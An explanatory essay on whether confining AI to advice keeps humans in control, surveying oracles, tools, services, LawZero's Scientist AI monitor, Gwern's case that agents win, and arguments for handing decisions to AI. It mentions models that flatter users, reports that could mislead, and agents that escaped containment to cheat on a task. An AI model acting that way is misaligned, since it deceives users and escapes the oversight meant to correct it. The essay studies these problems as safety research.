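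Suppose an AI recommends purchases for a hospital and a manager has to approve each one. If she approves everything, the hospital buys what the AI would have bought on its own. Her power to refuse still has some value, because she could start using it at any time, or the hospital could replace her with someone more careful.

Purchasing stays slower even if she reads nothing, because she still has to press the button. This limits how many purchases the AI can make through her and gives an auditor or a supplier time to notice a mistake. But if nobody checks during that time, the wrong drug still arrives, just a day later.

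Legal responsibility also survives, at least on paper. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, discusses a case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. Its developer kept the method secret. In 2016 the court let judges use the scores, with mandatory warnings about their limits, as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. Rost thinks this distinction works when the gap in ability is modest, because judges can still form their own view. (Researchers later found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information.)

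A judge who always followed the score would still sign the order, and an appeal court would hold the judge responsible for a decision that the score had in effect determined.

### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's objections

By 2008, people were regularly suggesting to Yudkowsky that a superintelligence should just answer questions and would then need no goals. He replied in *Dreams of Friendliness* that answering hard questions requires goal-directed search. The system has to decide what information to gather and how to analyse it, then find a good answer among a vast number of bad ones. People overlook this because answering feels effortless. Someone who tells a friend the time doesn't seem to be pursuing a goal, but they have bought a watch, learned to read it and chosen to help.

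Yudkowsky also asked whether the oracle would think about the consequences of its answers. If it doesn't share its users' values, it may not warn them that an answer will lead to disaster. But people hoped that by building an oracle they could avoid the problem of giving an AI those values.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky argued that AI should be a tool that reports plans rather than carrying them out. He pointed out that nearly all software can already run this way. He thought intelligence probably involves listing and scoring possible actions before taking any, so programmers could leave out the execution step. Such a tool, he argued, would have no reason to mislead anyone, and people could use it to test a goal safely before giving it to an agent.

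In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky argued that this sounds simple only when described in English. Google Maps can score routes with standard methods, but harder problems need new ones. Even for a Rubik's Cube, researchers took about 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. An AI that plans better than people would therefore have to do original research and write its own programs, whether or not it then acted on the results.

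Explaining the plan is also difficult. If someone had asked the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommended a move, the full answer would have been a search through billions of positions. A useful report has to leave out nearly all of that, so designers need a rule for what to include. If the program chooses whatever report leads to the best outcome by its own measure, it may tell the user something false. If it aims only to give the user accurate beliefs, it may make predictions that come true because the user believes them.

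Current chatbots have a mild version of this problem. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), explains that companies train them partly on human approval, and that people often prefer answers that tell them what they want to hear. A chatbot can therefore learn to flatter its users even if it can do nothing except talk. (Yoshua Bengio is one of the pioneers of the methods behind today's AI.)

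Yudkowsky's objections show that removing the last step doesn't make the plan safe, though removing it could still help. He wrote that he had tried to describe precisely what people gain from having a human approve an AI's suggestion, but had not made much progress.

### Bostrom's four types

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares four kinds of AI. The table follows the summary in *Superintelligence 15*:

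| Type | What it does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | What to ask and what to do with the answer |
| Tool | Works out and reports what would achieve a goal, without pursuing goals itself | Which goal to enter and whether to act |
| Genie | Carries out a broad command, then waits for the next | Each command |
| Sovereign | Acts by itself, possibly towards distant goals | What it should aim for at the start |

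Bostrom warns that it is not obvious whether an oracle is safer than a genie. The case for an oracle is that people could contain a genie only by restricting what it can do in the world, and they might then do better to ask an oracle for a blueprint. But an oracle gives great power to whoever controls it, and that person may use it badly. An operator with cruel aims would be more dangerous with an oracle that answers everything than with a system that could refuse.

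A genie or a sovereign could also describe what it is about to do and let people object. *Superintelligence 15* argues that such a preview may not help much, because the future is too complicated to describe in full and the AI has to choose which details to mention. If it predicts that people would hate a certain side effect, it can avoid that effect without asking. If it doesn't foresee that they would mind, it probably won't mention the effect. The preview helps most when the AI is unsure whether people would object. An oracle's summary of a plan has the same weakness.

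### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether a superintelligent system has to be a single mind pursuing a goal, an idea he traces to an idealised model of human decision makers. He proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job. For example, one system might design circuits, another might test them, and a third might translate the instructions.

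A service can act by itself instead of only giving advice. For example, a system can drive a delivery van, but its job ends when the parcel arrives. This limit can hold even if the operator approves everything, because a translation program cannot take on other tasks just because its user trusts it. Combining services is harder, because people slow the work down if they decide which service to use next, and an AI that decides for them may become the agent that the design was supposed to avoid.

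### Scientist AI

In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build an AI that predicts and explains without pursuing goals. It calls the design Scientist AI. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how it would work:

1. Software turns text into statements that separate facts from claims. Most sources become records of who said what, while measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts.
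2. A predictor learns to estimate how likely any statement is to be true, given all this evidence. Its training never rewards it for what happens after people hear a prediction.
3. For harder questions, an "explainer" proposes intermediate statements that might account for the evidence. The predictor estimates how likely each one is, and people can read the resulting argument.
4. Separate code decides whether to release the answer.

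Suppose a hundred websites claim that a supplement cures colds. A model trained to imitate them might learn to repeat the claim. Scientist AI would instead try to explain why the websites make the claim. The supplement might work, or its manufacturer might be paying for the posts. The same method should let the system learn from texts about ambition or revenge without acquiring those motives.

The release rule compares the risk of answering with the risk of staying silent. It measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of a specified harm. If that probability is 1 in 10,000 when the system stays silent and 1 in 1,000 when it answers, then answering adds

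ln(0.001 / 0.999) − ln(0.0001 / 0.9999) ≈ 2.3.

The system withholds the answer if the increase reaches a limit that people have set. This works only where silence is the safer choice, which may not be true for a doctor who needs an answer within a minute.

Predictions can also change what they predict. If the system announced that a bank would probably fail, customers might withdraw their money and make it fail. A forecast that the bank would survive might be equally accurate, because customers would then stay calm. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between such forecasts to the separate code, which has to follow rules that people can inspect. The predictor therefore has no incentive to favor either outcome, but someone still has to decide which forecast to announce.

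### What the safety theorem covers

Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. They imagine all the predictors that training could produce and group them by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share. Then

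chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof is short once C and R are given, so the argument depends mainly on whether they are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because causing a great disaster would require a predictor to underestimate the danger many times in a coordinated way. They expect C to be small because training doesn't reward predictors for the effects of their answers, and so gives dangerous predictors no direct advantage.

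These arguments are reasonable, but they depend on how a real system turns out. The paper lists requirements for the software that separates facts from claims, but it does not provide finished software. It also acknowledges that a goal-seeking process could in principle develop inside the predictor without appearing in its explanations.

The theorem covers only harm from the predictor's own hidden goals. People could still misuse honest predictions, and the evidence might not reveal a danger. The theorem also does not show that an agent built around the predictor would be safe.

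As of late 2026, Scientist AI is still a plan. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), an enthusiastic article about the project, reports that LawZero started with $40 million in donations and aims to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the mathematical argument as a foundation for that work.

Scientist AI's first planned use is to monitor other companies' agents, not to advise people. It would estimate whether each action an agent is about to take could cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high. It would have the power to refuse that a human operator has in the earlier proposals, and could use it far faster. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier account of the design, also suggests using Scientist AI as a research tool to help people build even smarter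 AI more safely.

### Gwern's argument that agents will win

The online writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that keeping AI advisory is unstable, because agents will be more useful and more intelligent than tools.

The argument about usefulness starts with the observation that someone who asks for directions wants to arrive, and would often rather have a car that drives itself. Waiting for a person also takes up a larger share of the time as the AI improves. Suppose a decision takes two seconds, one for the computer and one for the person who approves it. Removing the person makes the process twice as fast. If the computer becomes 100 times as fast, the decision takes 1.01 seconds with the person and 0.01 without, so removing the person makes it 101 times as fast. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where firms can't wait for many people to approve trades.

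People who only approve decisions also lose practice. Gwern expects they will eventually introduce more errors than they correct, at which point caution is no longer a good reason to keep them. Human partners in chess reached that point when they began to lose games through slips such as clicking on the wrong move.

Gwern's argument about intelligence, which is less familiar, is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a metal part fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and engineers want to know that temperature to within one degree. They would need roughly 1,000 tests at random temperatures. A system that chose each test could start at 500 degrees, see whether the part failed, and keep halving the remaining range. It would need 10 tests, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

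For some skills, a system that can't choose its actions may never see a success. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never pick up a cup, so a program can learn very little about gripping from a record of random movements. An agent can instead make its best attempt, see how close it came and improve on it. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves from old games, but it became superhuman by playing against itself.

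Gwern extends the argument to the choices a program makes about its own computation and design. A program can learn which part of a picture to examine, how long to work on a problem, or how to design a better version of itself. An agent can also do anything a tool can, since it can choose just to give advice. It should do at least as well as the tool once it has enough experience to learn when acting helps.

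### Learning like an agent, working as an adviser

Many of these advantages don't require an AI to act in the outside world. A program can choose which part of a picture to examine and then report its conclusion to a doctor. AlphaGo learned by choosing moves in millions of simulated games, but a person placed its stones on the board during its match in Seoul. Gwern's argument is therefore a stronger case for training AI through trial and error than for letting it control things in the outside world, such as a bank account.

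The metal-testing system could likewise suggest its 10 temperatures and let engineers run the tests. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky similarly suggested that a tool could explain what further data it needs and why, and that people could let it collect some kinds by itself once they had seen that this was safe. Waiting for people adds little delay if each test takes a day, but a robot arm that needed approval for every movement would learn extremely slowly.

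Bengio also wants to avoid trial-and-error training because rewarding a system for results leads it to look for ways to get them. It may keep doing so even when it can only talk to people, so limiting it to advice doesn't make that advice disinterested. Scientist AI gives up this kind of training on real-world outcomes, so Gwern's argument remains a serious challenge to it. The predictor may turn out to be less capable than agents, and LawZero has yet to show that it can compete with them.

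### The prediction and the result

Karnofsky predicted that tools would be the normal form of advanced AI. The first popular chatbots fitted that description fairly well, since they answered questions and left people to act. In the 2023 discussion *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, one commenter credited Karnofsky with partly anticipating these chatbots, but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate because developers were turning them into agents as fast as they could.

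By late 2026 the leading models work as agents. Bengio writes that companies first train them to imitate human writing and then put them through several kinds of trial-and-error training, in which they learn, for example, to reason through problems with checkable answers and to complete tasks by using software and dealing with people. Some have since misbehaved seriously, for example by escaping the systems that contained them in order to cheat on a task.

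This strongly supports Gwern's claim that people would want agents, but it is weaker evidence that agents are inherently more intelligent. Trial-and-error training has made models better at reasoning, as Gwern would expect, but a model can practise mathematics without acting outside the computer. Nobody has spent as much on a purely advisory system as on agents, so the two have not been fairly compared. LawZero's $40 million is tiny compared with the budgets of the companies that build the leading models.

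Bengio argues that the misbehaviour follows from the path these companies have chosen, and that better governance and a different way of training could prevent it. On this view, agents have spread because of choices and incentives, so their spread doesn't show that advisory AI is impossible. That is a fair point, but the incentives remain. Even if Scientist AI works, a company that waits for human approval may lose customers to one that doesn't.

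In 2008, one reader of *Dreams of Friendliness* warned that whoever built an oracle might be overrun by a robot army belonging to someone less patient. Another replied that if researchers could cooperate to make AI safe at all, they could also agree to build only oracles. Karnofsky thought the danger of a race called for security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026), Bengio calls on companies, governments and laboratory staff to stop developing ever more capable systems.

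Society might not need human approval for everything. A hospital could let an AI reorder bandages by itself and require approval only for new drugs. The AI would then be an agent for most purchases and an adviser for the few that could do the most harm. (Connecting an airliner's collision-avoidance computer to its autopilot makes the opposite choice for an emergency, because waiting for the pilot is itself dangerous.)

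### Handing over decisions deliberately

Some people think humanity should aim to hand important decisions to AI once it is good enough. The pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for this in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal guest post for the research organisation Forethought. The author expects future AI to be wiser and kinder than people, and fast enough to keep up with a rapidly changing world. The author also wants these systems to keep questioning their own values, because every past society has made terrible moral mistakes and ours probably has too.

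Advice might not be enough to correct those mistakes, because people can ignore it. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of wild animal suffering. If a superintelligent AI told people that this mattered enormously, most probably wouldn't care. The same could happen with the welfare of digital minds, which might one day vastly outnumber humans. An operator who rejects good moral advice could then do more harm than one who accepts all advice.

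Bentham's Bulldog sets demanding conditions for the handover. People should have strong evidence that the AI isn't hiding its aims. The AI should have stable values that change only for good reasons, be better at philosophy than the best humans, and have proved itself on less important decisions, such as running a company. People should also spend a period making high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI, as a test before giving it more power. Current models don't meet these conditions. Luna was losing money on a small shop in San Francisco, so it would not pass the company test.

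One objection is that people would lose their say. Bentham's Bulldog answers that voters already hand decisions to elected representatives, and that the quality of decisions may matter more than who makes them. People could also keep control of the solar system while AI decided how to use the rest of the universe. But voters can usually judge roughly how their representatives have done and replace them, and it is much less clear that they could do either with a superintelligence.

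### Authority that people cannot follow

Rost's paper is about that difficulty. It considers a superintelligent AI with binding authority over a limited area, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. People can in theory suspend or replace the AI, and Rost assumes that it is at least trying to do its job.

Rost compares a powerful advisory AI with a central bank. Politicians may not follow all of a bank's reasoning, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question its governor and appoint a new one. If one check is weak, the others still work. With an AI far beyond human ability, the checks fail together because people can't evaluate its explanations, can't tell whether a bad result was its fault, and may not be able to make it accept a correction. They would still have the legal power to override it but wouldn't know when to use that power.

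Some of this might be a technical problem. Rost distinguishes hidden reasoning, which better methods of inspecting AI could reveal, from reasoning that humans couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Only the second kind makes it impossible in principle to justify decisions to the people they affect. Rost thinks political theory doesn't yet have an answer to it.

Rost takes seriously the argument that people only need to see good results from the handover, but sees a problem with it. People need their own way to measure results, and a superintelligence might be the only one able to tell whether the measure captures what they care about. It might also influence the measure. People could ask the AI whether it is doing well, as Bentham's Bulldog suggests for questions about objective morality, but this works only if they have already established that they can trust its answer.

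Another objection is that Rost's standards come from democratic theory, so an AI ruler was bound to fail them. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks largely meet the accountability standard. The objection still has some force because someone who cares only about outcomes may reject the standards altogether, though that person also needs a way to find out whether the outcomes are good.

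Rost's argument about authority also applies to advice that people feel they have to accept, even though an adviser has no authority. A government that always followed an AI's recommendations would have the legal right to refuse them, but it would have the same trouble knowing when to refuse. The problem is smaller where people can judge results for themselves, and Rost suggests limiting the AI's authority to such areas. For example, a city could hold an AI accountable for shortening bus journeys without understanding how it planned the timetable.

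### When advice is different from action

Limiting an AI to giving advice makes a difference if someone who decides whether to follow the advice can find a reason to refuse and is free to do so. The hospital manager needs her own information or a pharmacist to ask, and enough time to use them. She also needs to be free to refuse without losing her job or leaving patients untreated. If the AI can get the same purchase approved through another manager, her refusal changes little.

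Keeping an AI advisory can help even when the human reviewer approves every recommendation, if human speed keeps the number of actions small or gives others a chance to stop a harmful one. Otherwise, the review only delays what the AI would have done by itself. A hospital, for example, could test whether a reviewer catches bad recommendations by occasionally adding one it knows to be bad, and cancelling the order if she approves it.
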